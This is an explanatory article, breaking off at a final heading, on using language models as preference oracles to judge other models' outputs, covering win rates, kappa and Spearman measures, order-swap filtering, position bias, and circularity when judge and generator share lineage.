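# Using a strong preference oracle to judge model outputs, and the risk of circularity when judge and generator are related

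## What is a preference oracle, and why is a language model used as one?

A preference oracle is the judge whose verdicts an evaluation treats as correct when it compares two answers to the same request. The judge can be a person, a crowd of people or a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers need such a judge because much of what people want from a language model has no answer key. A program can mark a multiple-choice question in chemistry, but a cover letter or advice about a broken boiler has many acceptable versions and many worse ones, and a judge has to tell them apart.

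People can serve as the preference oracle. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced a website where users chat with two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one. A language model can also serve as the oracle, which is known as LLM-as-a-judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) lists scalability and explainability as two advantages of this approach. Two benchmarks that use model judges recur throughout this literature. *AlpacaEval* has 805 fairly open-ended instructions. Arena-Hard has 500 harder and more technical ones, which Li, Chiang and colleagues selected from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024).

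### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, in at most three sentences, for a ten-year-old. The generator, which is the model under test, replies in three plain sentences. The baseline, a fixed model used for comparison with every generator, replies in six sentences and mentions the wavelength of light. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the prompt and both answers, labelled (a) and (b), without the names of the models that wrote them.

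The judge also receives a short set of instructions, such as those Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) used in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*. The judge must first consider how precisely an answer follows the prompt's instruction, and only then its helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. An answer should contain neither more nor less than the prompt requested. The judge must reply "Output (a)" or "Output (b)", with no explanation and no ties. Under these rules the three-sentence answer should win, even if a physicist might prefer the other one.

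Evaluators then give the judge the same pair with the answers in reverse order, because a verdict can depend on which answer comes first. If the judge picks the three-sentence answer both times, they keep the verdict. If it picks "Output (a)" both times, it has chosen by position, so its picks don't show which answer is better.

A common way to handle such a conflict, described in the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), is to count the pair as a tie. Liu and colleagues instead discarded conflicting pairs when they used the verdicts to test other judges, because they took a reversal as a sign that the oracle was uncertain. With their main oracle, OpenAI's GPT-4o, this filter removed 50.7% of the comparisons on Arena-Hard and 58.3% on AlpacaEval. *AlpacaEval* itself judges each pair once, in random order. Over hundreds of prompts, this keeps position from systematically favouring either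 side, but it doesn't show which individual verdicts are unreliable.

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the generator's answer to the baseline system's. A generator that wins on 300 of 500 prompts has a win rate of 60%. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. The first version of AlpacaEval compared every model with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time, which left little room to tell better models apart. AlpacaEval 2.0 switched to a stronger baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself because identical answers each count as half a win.

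Arena-Hard refines this scheme by having the judge write its own solution to the prompt before comparing the answers, then rate its preference on a five-point scale, so that a large loss lowers a generator's score more than a narrow one. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgements per generator. Li and colleagues convert these into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests.

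### Measuring agreement between judges and between rankings

Win rates rank models as writers. To rank them as judges, an evaluator has to measure how well each model's verdicts match the oracle's, and the raw percentage of matches flatters everyone, since a coin toss will match about half the time on a two-way choice. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

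κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed share of matching verdicts, and Pe is the share that would match if the two judges chose independently, given how often each picks each option. If a model matches the oracle on 80% of pairs where chance gives 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which means the model achieves 60% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means the verdicts always match, 0 means they match as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they match less often.

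Liu and colleagues preferred kappa to accuracy because accuracy is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose the oracle picks the first answer in 90 of 100 pairs. A judge that always picks the first answer, without reading either one, would have an accuracy of 90% but a kappa of zero.

Spearman's rank correlation works one level up, on whole rankings. Put a set of models in order as writers, put them in order again as judges, and for each model take d, the difference between its two ranks. With n models and no ties,

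ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. If five models keep their places except that the top two trade, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Over fifteen models, a correlation of 0.97 is what results when eleven hold the same rank in both lists and the other four are each two places out. The generation-evaluation correlation, which measures whether better writers are also better judges, is a Spearman correlation between a ranking by win rate and a ranking by kappa.

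The formula uses only ranks, so the size of the gaps between models doesn't affect the result. Li and colleagues give the example of two benchmarks that both rank the stronger of two models first, but one gives it a 60% chance of winning and the other gives it 90%. Both benchmarks get the same score on Spearman's measure.

### What the word "oracle" assumes

A preference oracle is a judge whose preferences the evaluation's designer chooses to treat as correct. Liu and colleagues define the term as "gold-standard evaluator" and allow either a human or a model in the role. When another judge disagrees with the oracle, the evaluation counts the disagreement as that judge's error, even if the oracle misread the prompt. The design also assumes that one output in every pair it keeps is better than the other, which is a strong assumption when comparing, for example, two decent cover letters.

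A model used as an oracle in one study may be treated as fallible in another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the votes of Chatbot Arena users as the ground truth. It uses GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rate those votes would give, then corrects the estimate with a calibration sample of human-labelled comparisons, a tenth of the data in the main test.

Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. For *AlpacaEval*, four crowd workers judged the same pair of answers for each of about 650 instructions, and a single worker disagreed with the majority of the other three 34.3% of the time. The AlpacaEval documentation warns that crowd workers often favour style over factual accuracy. Liu and colleagues use Chatbot Arena's rankings as their human reference for lack of anything better, but concede that the rankings are not a true gold standard because Chatbot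 Arena's data collection is so opaque.

### Why the oracle is usually a model

Language models are used as preference oracles mainly because they are cheaper and faster than human judges. According to *AlpacaEval*'s published figures, 1,000 judgements from crowd workers paid $21 an hour cost $300 and took about ten hours, while the same number from a GPT-4 judge cost $13.60 and took 24 minutes. These figures date from the early GPT-4 period, and both prices will have changed since.

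The gap widens further in experiments about judging itself. Ranking fifteen generators on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, in both orders, takes 15,000 judgements. At the crowd-work rate, that is $4,500 and roughly 150 hours of labour for one oracle on one benchmark. Liu and colleagues used each of fifteen models as the oracle in turn, and few researchers would attempt that with fifteen separate panels of people.

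They also estimated the fees to model providers for evaluating one new generator:

| Evaluation | Prompts | Baseline system | Order of answers | What the judge returns | Cost per generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | random, one judgement | a graded preference | about $10 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4 (version 0314) | both orders | its own solution, then a five-point rating | about $20 |
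| GPT-4o as judge, on Arena-Hard's prompts | 500 | GPT-4 (version 0314) | both orders | "Output (a)" or "Output (b)" | about $2 |

The last two rows use the same prompts, but their costs differ tenfold, probably in large part because of text length. Providers charge by the amount of text, and Arena-Hard's judge writes a full solution before each rating.

The remaining advantage of a language model is repeatability. Crowd workers disagreed with the majority of their fellow workers 34.3% of the time. *AlpacaEval* reports that its GPT-4 judge disagreed with its own most frequent verdict 14.6% of the time. Another laboratory can also send the same pairs to the same model with the same instructions, but it cannot reassemble the same group of crowd workers.

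That holds only while the model is available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0314, Arena-Hard's baseline, and for gpt-4-1106-preview, the version of GPT-4 Turbo that was AlpacaEval's baseline and the default judge on both benchmarks. A user later reported in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that gpt-4-1106-preview was gone. Benchmarks can still use a withdrawn baseline's stored answers, but nobody can get new verdicts from a withdrawn judge. Because of this risk, Liu and colleagues evaluated mostly open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, but their main oracle, GPT-4o, is not open-weight.

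### Lineage, and two ways of going in a circle

A model judge also differs from a human judge in that it may be related to the models it judges. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms of relatedness, which together make up lineage.

- **Same model.** One model both writes and judges, as when GPT-4o rates answers by GPT-4o.
- **Inheritance.** A developer derives one model from another, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or by training a different model on its outputs. A small Mistral model that learns from 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o inherits from GPT-4o, although different companies built the two.
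- **Same family.** The models belong to one developer's series and share an architecture or much of their training data, like the versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Li, Sun and colleagues drew up the list for a judge and a model that writes training data, but it applies to any two models. Inheritance is often the hardest relationship to establish from outside, because most developers do not disclose what they trained on. In every case, shared origins could give the two models similar preferences in format, wording or style, so that the judge rewards an answer for looking familiar. It takes careful experiments to establish whether judges do this, and how much of any apparent favouritism is due to the answers being good.

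Shared lineage therefore creates a risk of one kind of circularity, in which a judge evaluates models related to it. This can happen even in a simple leaderboard. If GPT-4o ranks GPT-4o mini against a Llama model, the judge is related to one of the models it ranks, whether or not anyone later computes a correlation.

A separate circularity appears when one judge supplies both sides of a comparison, even if that judge is unrelated to the models being compared. In the generation-evaluation correlation, the oracle's verdicts determine each model's win rate as a writer and also serve as the answer key for testing it as a judge. Liu and colleagues used the same labels for both purposes, except for the pairs they had filtered out. Suppose the oracle, whether a model or a human, favors bulleted lists. A model with the same bias wins more often as a writer because it produces lists, and matches the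 answer key more often as a judge because it votes for them. This raises the correlation between the two rankings even if readers find the lists tiresome.

Both circularities can be present at once. In the main experiment of Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o supplied the verdicts for both rankings. The fifteen models included its relatives GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the baseline systems were versions of GPT-4. When they later tried each of the fifteen models as the oracle, they left that model out of the rankings, since it would agree perfectly with itself, but kept its relatives. For example, when Llama 3 70B was the oracle, the fourteen remaining models included four others from the Llama 3 series.

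## How is the link between writing well and judging well measured?

The generation-evaluation correlation expresses the link between writing and judging as a single number. Liu and colleagues, who defined it, call it GE-consistency. For a set of models M, an oracle J and a set of prompts I,

c(M; J, I) = C(R_g, R_e)

R_g is the ranking of the models as writers, based on the oracle J's verdicts on their answers to the prompts. R_e is the ranking of the same models as judges, based on how well their own verdicts on such answers match J's. C is a measure of rank correlation, here Spearman's. The result can change with the choice of oracle, models or prompts. It was mostly lower when weaker models served as the oracle.

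### From verdicts to a correlation

The main experiment used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the oracle. The 15 models were five from Meta's Llama series, four from Alibaba's Qwen series, three from Google's Gemma series, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and Tülu 2, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 2.

1. Each model answers every prompt in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.
2. GPT-4o compares each answer with the baseline system's answer to the same prompt, once in each order. The resulting win rates give R_g.
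3. The researchers set aside every pair on which GPT-4o reversed its preference after the order swap.
4. Each of the 15 models judges the remaining pairs, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the answer key. The models' kappas give R_e.
5. Spearman's formula compares the two rankings.

Step 4 reuses the verdicts from step 2, so one answer in every test pair comes from the baseline system. A model rarely judges its own work, because before filtering only one pair in fifteen contains an answer it generated.

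On the pairs left after filtering, kappa and plain accuracy rank the judges identically. Each pair appears in both orders, so the correct reply is "Output (a)" exactly half the time. Chance agreement is then 50% however often a judge picks "Output (a)", and kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one.

An invented example with five models and four prompts shows the whole calculation. In the table below, "win" means the oracle preferred the model's answer to the baseline's in both orders, "loss" means it preferred the baseline's in both, and "split" means its preference changed with the order. A split counts as one win out of two.

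| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | win | win | win | split | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| B | win | win | split | split | 6/8 = 75% |
| C | split | split | split | split | 4/8 = 50% |
| D | split | split | loss | loss | 2/8 = 25% |
| E | split | loss | loss | loss | 1/8 = 12.5% |

The filter removes ten of the 20 pairs because they are splits. Each of the five models then judges the other ten in both orders, which makes 20 questions per model.

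| Model | Rank as writer | Matches with the oracle | Kappa | Rank as judge | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 17 of 20 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 18 of 20 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 15 of 20 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 11 of 20 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 13 of 20 | 0.3 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Model C is tested like the others, but the test includes none of its answers because C was so evenly matched with the baseline that the oracle reached no firm preference between them.

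### The results with GPT-4o as oracle

Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.839 on AlpacaEval and 0.971 on Arena-Hard. The correlation was about 0.94 on WildBench, a third set of prompts with a more even mix of creative writing, reasoning and information seeking.

The Arena-Hard result can be reproduced from the paper's published scores. The win rates below are based on GPT-4o's judgments. The kappas come from AlignEval, a benchmark the paper built from a reduced set of the same comparisons, and they give the same correlation of 0.971.

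| Model | Win rate | Rank as writer | Kappa | Rank as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.9% | 1 | 0.79 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.3% | 3 | 0.72 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.6% | 4 | 0.74 | 3 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 50.4% | 5 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.8% | 6 | 0.55 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | 7 | 0.48 | 8 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 40.1% | 8 | 0.52 | 7 |
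| Gemma 2 9B | 34.4% | 9 | 0.39 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 33.8% | 10 | 0.26 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 11 | 0.26 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.0% | 12 | 0.27 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% | 13 | 0.06 | 15 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 23.3% | 14 | 0.26 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.1% | 15 | 0.11 | 14 |

No model's position differs by more than two places between the two rankings. The correlation also stayed stable when Liu and colleagues left out each of the fifteen models in turn, so it doesn't depend on any single model.

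The correlation depends on how varied the models are. The first 15 range from Gemma 2 2B, with two billion parameters, to models with more than 70 billion, and most of the rank order reflects that spread. Liu and colleagues later scored eight more models on AlignEval, most of them strong, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Spearman correlation is 0.89 across all 23 models, but only 0.44 among the 13 that beat the baseline more often than not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, ranks second of the 13 as a writer and tenth as a judge, while Llama 3.3 70B ranks twelfth as a writer and fifth as a judge.

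Correlations usually shrink when the range narrows, and 13 models is a small sample, so 0.44 is a rough estimate. Still, it suggests the headline correlation mostly reflects the gap between weak and strong models. The headline figure would be a poor guide to which of two leading models is the better judge.

The order of some closely scored models may also be due to chance. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculated how many prompts are needed to rank two models by comparing each with a shared baseline. If the better model does better on 55% of the prompts where the two results differ, a reliable ranking requires 617 such prompts. Many prompts give both models the same result, so the total needed is between about 1,000 and 1,400. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, and the win rates of Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B in the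 table above differ by only 0.7 percentage points.

#### Why AlpacaEval gave a lower figure

Liu and colleagues think the gap between AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard arises because Arena-Hard's more technical prompts make judging more objective and stable. This is plausible, since two judges are more likely to agree on whether a program works than on which of two poems is better. But they didn't test this explanation separately, and WildBench's 0.94 fits it only loosely, because WildBench also includes many open-ended tasks.

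The baseline system is another possible cause. Five of the fifteen models beat Arena-Hard's baseline, the older GPT-4, more often than not. Under AlpacaEval's own scoring, which uses a different judge, none of the fifteen won more than half of its comparisons with that benchmark's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. So AlpacaEval's baseline was at the top of the field, while Arena-Hard's was nearer the middle.

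Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of baseline matters. They tried each of 22 models as the baseline on a newer version of Arena-Hard with 750 prompts, and compared each resulting ranking with one based on every possible pairing of models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models appear in the same order in both rankings. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using a mid-ranked model, Gemma 3 27B, as the baseline gave 0.957. Using the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, gave the lowest score, 0.818. On about 500 prompts o3 beat every other model, so those prompts couldn't help distinguish the others. They saw the same pattern on AlpacaEval.

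A noisier ranking of writers would lower the generation-evaluation correlation even if the prompts made no difference. Separating the effect of noise from that of the prompts would require running both prompt sets against the same range of baselines.

### What the filter removes and what it keeps

The correlation depends heavily on the consistency filter. When Liu and colleagues kept every pair, the correlation fell from 0.971 to 0.793 on Arena-Hard and from 0.839 to 0.743 on AlpacaEval. They suggest that the filter removes unreliable pairs, either because the outputs are too similar for an objective preference or because the oracle's choice is effectively random.

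Random guessing can't fully explain GPT-4o's reversal rates of 50.7% and 58.3%. An oracle that tossed a coin for every verdict would reverse on half of all pairs, so a higher rate means that position was swaying many of the verdicts. Coin tosses would also pass the filter half the time, when both favoured the same answer, so some of the remaining labels may still be noise.

Other judges have similar problems. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports reversals on 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, a newer model, reversed on 46.0% of pairs in one dataset and 55.6% in another. These rates depend heavily on the pairs, so they can't be used to rank the judges, but GPT-4o's figures are not unusual.

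Reversed pairs do more harm than ordinary noise because they raise the scores of judges that share the oracle's position bias. In the invented example, suppose the oracle chose whichever answer came first on all ten splits. Model B matched the oracle on 18 of the 20 filtered questions. If B picks the same answer in both orders, it can match the oracle on only half of the 20 questions that the splits add, for a total of 28 out of 40 and a kappa of 0.40. A judge that does as well as B on the clear pairs but picks the first answer when unsure would match all 20 added questions, for a total of 38 out of 40 and a kappa of 0.87. Without the filter, R_e therefore partly measures whether a model shares GPT-4o's position bias.

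This is a good reason to filter, but the filter also changes which pairs make up the test. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) studied order swaps on texts whose quality people had already rated. One of their collections held 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders 66% of the time on the quarter of pairs with the closest teacher ratings, and 96% of the time on the quarter with ratings furthest apart. If the same holds for model answers, the filter removes mainly pairs that are close in quality.

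Brocai and Becker argue that a judge's mistakes on close pairs hardly disturb a ranking of models, unlike mistakes on distant pairs. Across their 12 combinations of judge and text collection, how well a judge reproduced the human ranking correlated at 0.90 with its consistency on distant pairs, but at only 0.25 with its consistency on close pairs. In so small a sample, a correlation of 0.25 can't be distinguished from chance. They add that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and when the models being compared are nearly equal, as they usually are at the top of a leaderboard.

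The filter can also discard pairs that have a clear right answer, because a judge may reverse its verdict even on a pair that a careful reader would find easy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested a related rule, which counts a reversal as a tie, on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark. The rule lowered every judge's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points because it discarded correct verdicts on clear-cut cases.

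More important for circularity, the filter can't detect a consistent bias. If GPT-4o prefers bulleted lists, it will choose the list in both orders, and the pair will stay in the test with the list marked as correct. The filter may even make such biases more prominent, because it keeps pairs where GPT-4o's preference is firm, whatever the reason. The 0.971 therefore measures how well models predict GPT-4o's preference on the half of the comparisons where that preference survives an order swap, not whether the preference is right.

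### Whether a model agrees with itself

An older measure with a similar name, generator-validator consistency, measures whether a model's answers agree with its own judgments of those answers. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example from September 2023, in which ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8 but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false.

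One test has a model answer a question and then, in a fresh prompt, check its own answer. A model that approved everything would get a perfect score, so some tasks also ask for a deliberately wrong answer and count the model as consistent only if it then rejects that answer. Other tasks have the model choose between two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, where guessing would give about 50%. Its consistency ranged from 95% on trivia questions to 52% on a task in which the instructions conflicted with an assigned persona.

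*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested many candidate answers, not just the model's favourite, and correlated how likely the model was to produce each one with how strongly it endorsed it. Gemma 2 2B, for example, judged that a poodle is a mammal but was unlikely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". The correlation was 0.76 for questions about categories like this one and 0.58 for questions about synonyms.

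A low figure here isn't always a fault. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct answers to the same question, and a good checker should accept both, but most people would say the first. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, therefore correct for how common an answer is. Their adjusted score for an answer y to a question x is

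s(y | x) = log p_G(y | x) − log p_G′(y | x)

where p_G is the probability that the model gives y when asked for a correct answer, and p_G′ is the probability that it gives y when asked for an incorrect one. A phrase that is merely common scores high on both, and the subtraction largely cancels this out.

Training can also affect a model's writing and judging differently. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) taught eight open-weight models invented facts and tracked when each model could state a fact and when it could confirm one. The models learned to confirm facts before they could state them, and they retained the ability to confirm better during later training on unrelated material. When the researchers then changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well.

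Models that often fail to confirm their own answers can still show a high generation-evaluation correlation, as Liu and colleagues point out, because the measure depends only on whether the models rank in the same order as writers and as judges. Suppose three models confirm their own answers 55%, 60% and 65% of the time, which are all poor scores. If the first is the worst of the three at both writing and judging, and the third is the best at both, the correlation is 1. Conversely, three models could confirm their own answers every time and still rank in opposite orders as writers and as judges, because confirming one's own answer takes no skill at telling two other models' answers apart.

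A model's agreement with itself isn't a sign of quality either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten leading models on 491 concepts. In a typical test, a model produced an example of a concept and later had to judge whether the example was valid. Self-agreement varied widely, and the models' accuracy on the benchmarks that supplied the questions didn't explain the differences. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model tested, agreed with itself almost perfectly on several tests where the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse.

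The researchers then compared these scores with a set of medical errors that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the errors, even after the researchers accounted for medical knowledge. This pattern held only across models, so a model's self-agreement on a given concept didn't predict its errors on that concept. Self-agreement and errors may be linked because a model with a settled misconception will write it down and then approve it.

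## What makes a preference oracle strong?

A strong preference oracle agrees with careful human judges, and it picks the right answer when there is one to check. It gives the same verdict when an evaluator swaps the order of the two answers or repeats the question. It doesn't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also has enough knowledge of the task to tell good work from bad. Many judges have only some of these properties, including GPT-4o, the oracle used for the 0.971 correlation.

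*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks. The table shows eight of them. Position bias is the distance, in percentage points, between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to whichever answer came first, so an unbiased judge scores zero.

| Judge | Agreement with experts (kappa, MT-Bench) | Correct on JudgeBench | Correct on RewardBench | Position bias |
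|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 96.4% | 95.6% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 95.6% | 94.3% | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 79.1% | 92.1% | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 66.4% | 89.2% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 81.2% | 94.0% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 66.7% | 88.3% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 80.4% | 91.9% | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 64.5% | 82.9% | 19.2 |

Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to keep conditions comparable, so these models may judge better in ordinary use.

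### Agreement with people, and with answers that can be checked

MT-Bench is a set of two-turn chat questions with answers that human experts have compared. On 2,391 of these comparisons, the 21 judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.376 to 0.511. Chance explains only part of this gap. On a two-way choice, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, not 0.511. Disagreements over ties probably account for much of the rest, because the agreement percentage leaves out pairs that the experts called ties.

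People may also agree with each other at a kappa of only about 0.5. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had three graduate-level researchers label 400 pairs of answers as A, B or tie. They dropped one annotator who left no notes, gave almost every pair the same high confidence rating, and had a kappa below 0.2 with both of the others. The remaining two chose the same label on 66.5% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.482. Even a very good judge can't agree with either of them much more than they agree with each other.

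Benchmarks with checkable answers avoid this ceiling. *JudgeBench* uses difficult pairs with one objectively correct answer, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, on the premise that crowd workers' preferences are a poor guide to factual and logical correctness on hard tasks. The 21 judges' scores are close together on MT-Bench but vary widely on JudgeBench. GPT-4o chose correctly on only 66.7% of JudgeBench pairs. Ranked by kappa, it fell from eighth on MT-Bench to eighteenth on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth to twentieth, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Liu and colleagues' main oracle therefore predicted human preferences fairly well but was weak at checking hard reasoning.

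Two judges already score above 95% on JudgeBench, which leaves little room for improvement. RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer, also has little room left, and its seven best judges have kappas within three points of each other. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) is a harder successor built from new human prompts. It is aimed mainly at reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. Its ICLR 2026 abstract, listed under the title *RewardEval*, reports scores about 20 points lower, on average, than on the original. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists results for 188 models on 1,824 items and marks the benchmark as not yet saturated.

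### What a reversal reveals

An order swap can separate two kinds of unreliability, random error and a habit of following position. Suppose a judge has a preferred answer in each pair and picks it with probability p, wherever it appears, with the two verdicts independent of each other. The judge reverses if it picks the preferred answer in the first order and the other answer in the second, which has probability p(1 − p), or if it does the opposite, which has the same probability. So the chance of a reversal is

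R = 2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)²

The squared term can't be negative, so R never exceeds 50%, and it reaches 50% only when the judge is guessing. Mixing easy and hard pairs doesn't raise this limit, because an average of numbers no greater than 50% is also no greater than 50%.

Now suppose that the judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q. It names different answers whenever it picks the same position twice:

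R = q² + (1 − q)² = ½ + 2(q − ½)²

If a judge ignores the content of two responses, swapping their order reverses its preference at least 50% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as the judge favors one position more strongly. A reversal rate above 50%, such as GPT-4o's on AlpacaEval, therefore shows that position affects at least some of the verdicts.

Awuni and colleagues applied both formulas to a panel they had built to study whether judges favour their own families. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. Overall, 55.4% of the pairs reversed.

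| Judge family | Pairs reversed | What the rate implies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% | too high for random error; pure position-following would need q ≈ 0.88 |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% | too high for random error; pure position-following would need q ≈ 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% | random error, position bias or both |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% | random error, position bias or both |

A rate below 50% doesn't clear a judge of position bias. Let a be the chance that it picks the better answer when that answer comes first, and b the chance when it comes second. Then

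R = ½ − 2(a − ½)(b − ½)

A judge that picks the better answer 90% of the time when it comes first (a = 0.9) and 60% when it comes second (b = 0.6) reverses its verdict on 42% of pairs when the answers are swapped, about the same as Qwen 2.5. An unbiased judge that is 70% accurate in either order (p = 0.7) also reverses on 42%. Asking each question twice in the same order would tell the two apart. The unbiased judge would still change its verdict on 42% of pairs, but the biased one would do so on only 33%.

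Across 16 of Norman and colleagues' judges, the median reversal rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

### Asking the same question again

Evaluators usually try to make a judge repeatable by fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely next word. Even then, verdicts can change between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs, all through one cloud platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%.

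Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge in the study, changed 4.9% of its verdicts between runs. The rate was about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, which implies that nearly all its instability came from roughly one comparison in eight. Those comparisons were close, and most of the effect averaged out over 500 prompts. Gemini's list of top models was the same in all ten runs, while the less stable Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the pairs of runs.

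Running the judge again can't make up for having too few prompts. According to Ayyagari, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in Gemini's ranking were too small to be statistically meaningful, mainly because there were too few prompts.

### Stable but wrong

A judge can be highly repeatable and still have serious faults. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues measured, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability (0.992 out of 1), but it also had the worst position bias and one of the lowest scores on JudgeBench.

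In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small judges that run locally, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A tiny model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times with the same instructions.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
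| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge was further from the human scores. The two judges also correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than either did with the human raters, so checking one judge against the other would have been falsely reassuring. Disagreement among the raters can't explain the result, because the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. That is very high for nine people scoring open-ended text, and they might agree less on answers from a better generator. The test still shows that a judge can give the same score three times and be more than 20 points too high each time.

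Running the same judge repeatedly also fails to expose errors that another judge would catch. Ayyagari used model generations, developers' product tiers and public leaderboards to predict 15 head-to-head results. Twelve of the predictions held in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but only eight held under every judge that tested them.

### Preferences that run in a circle

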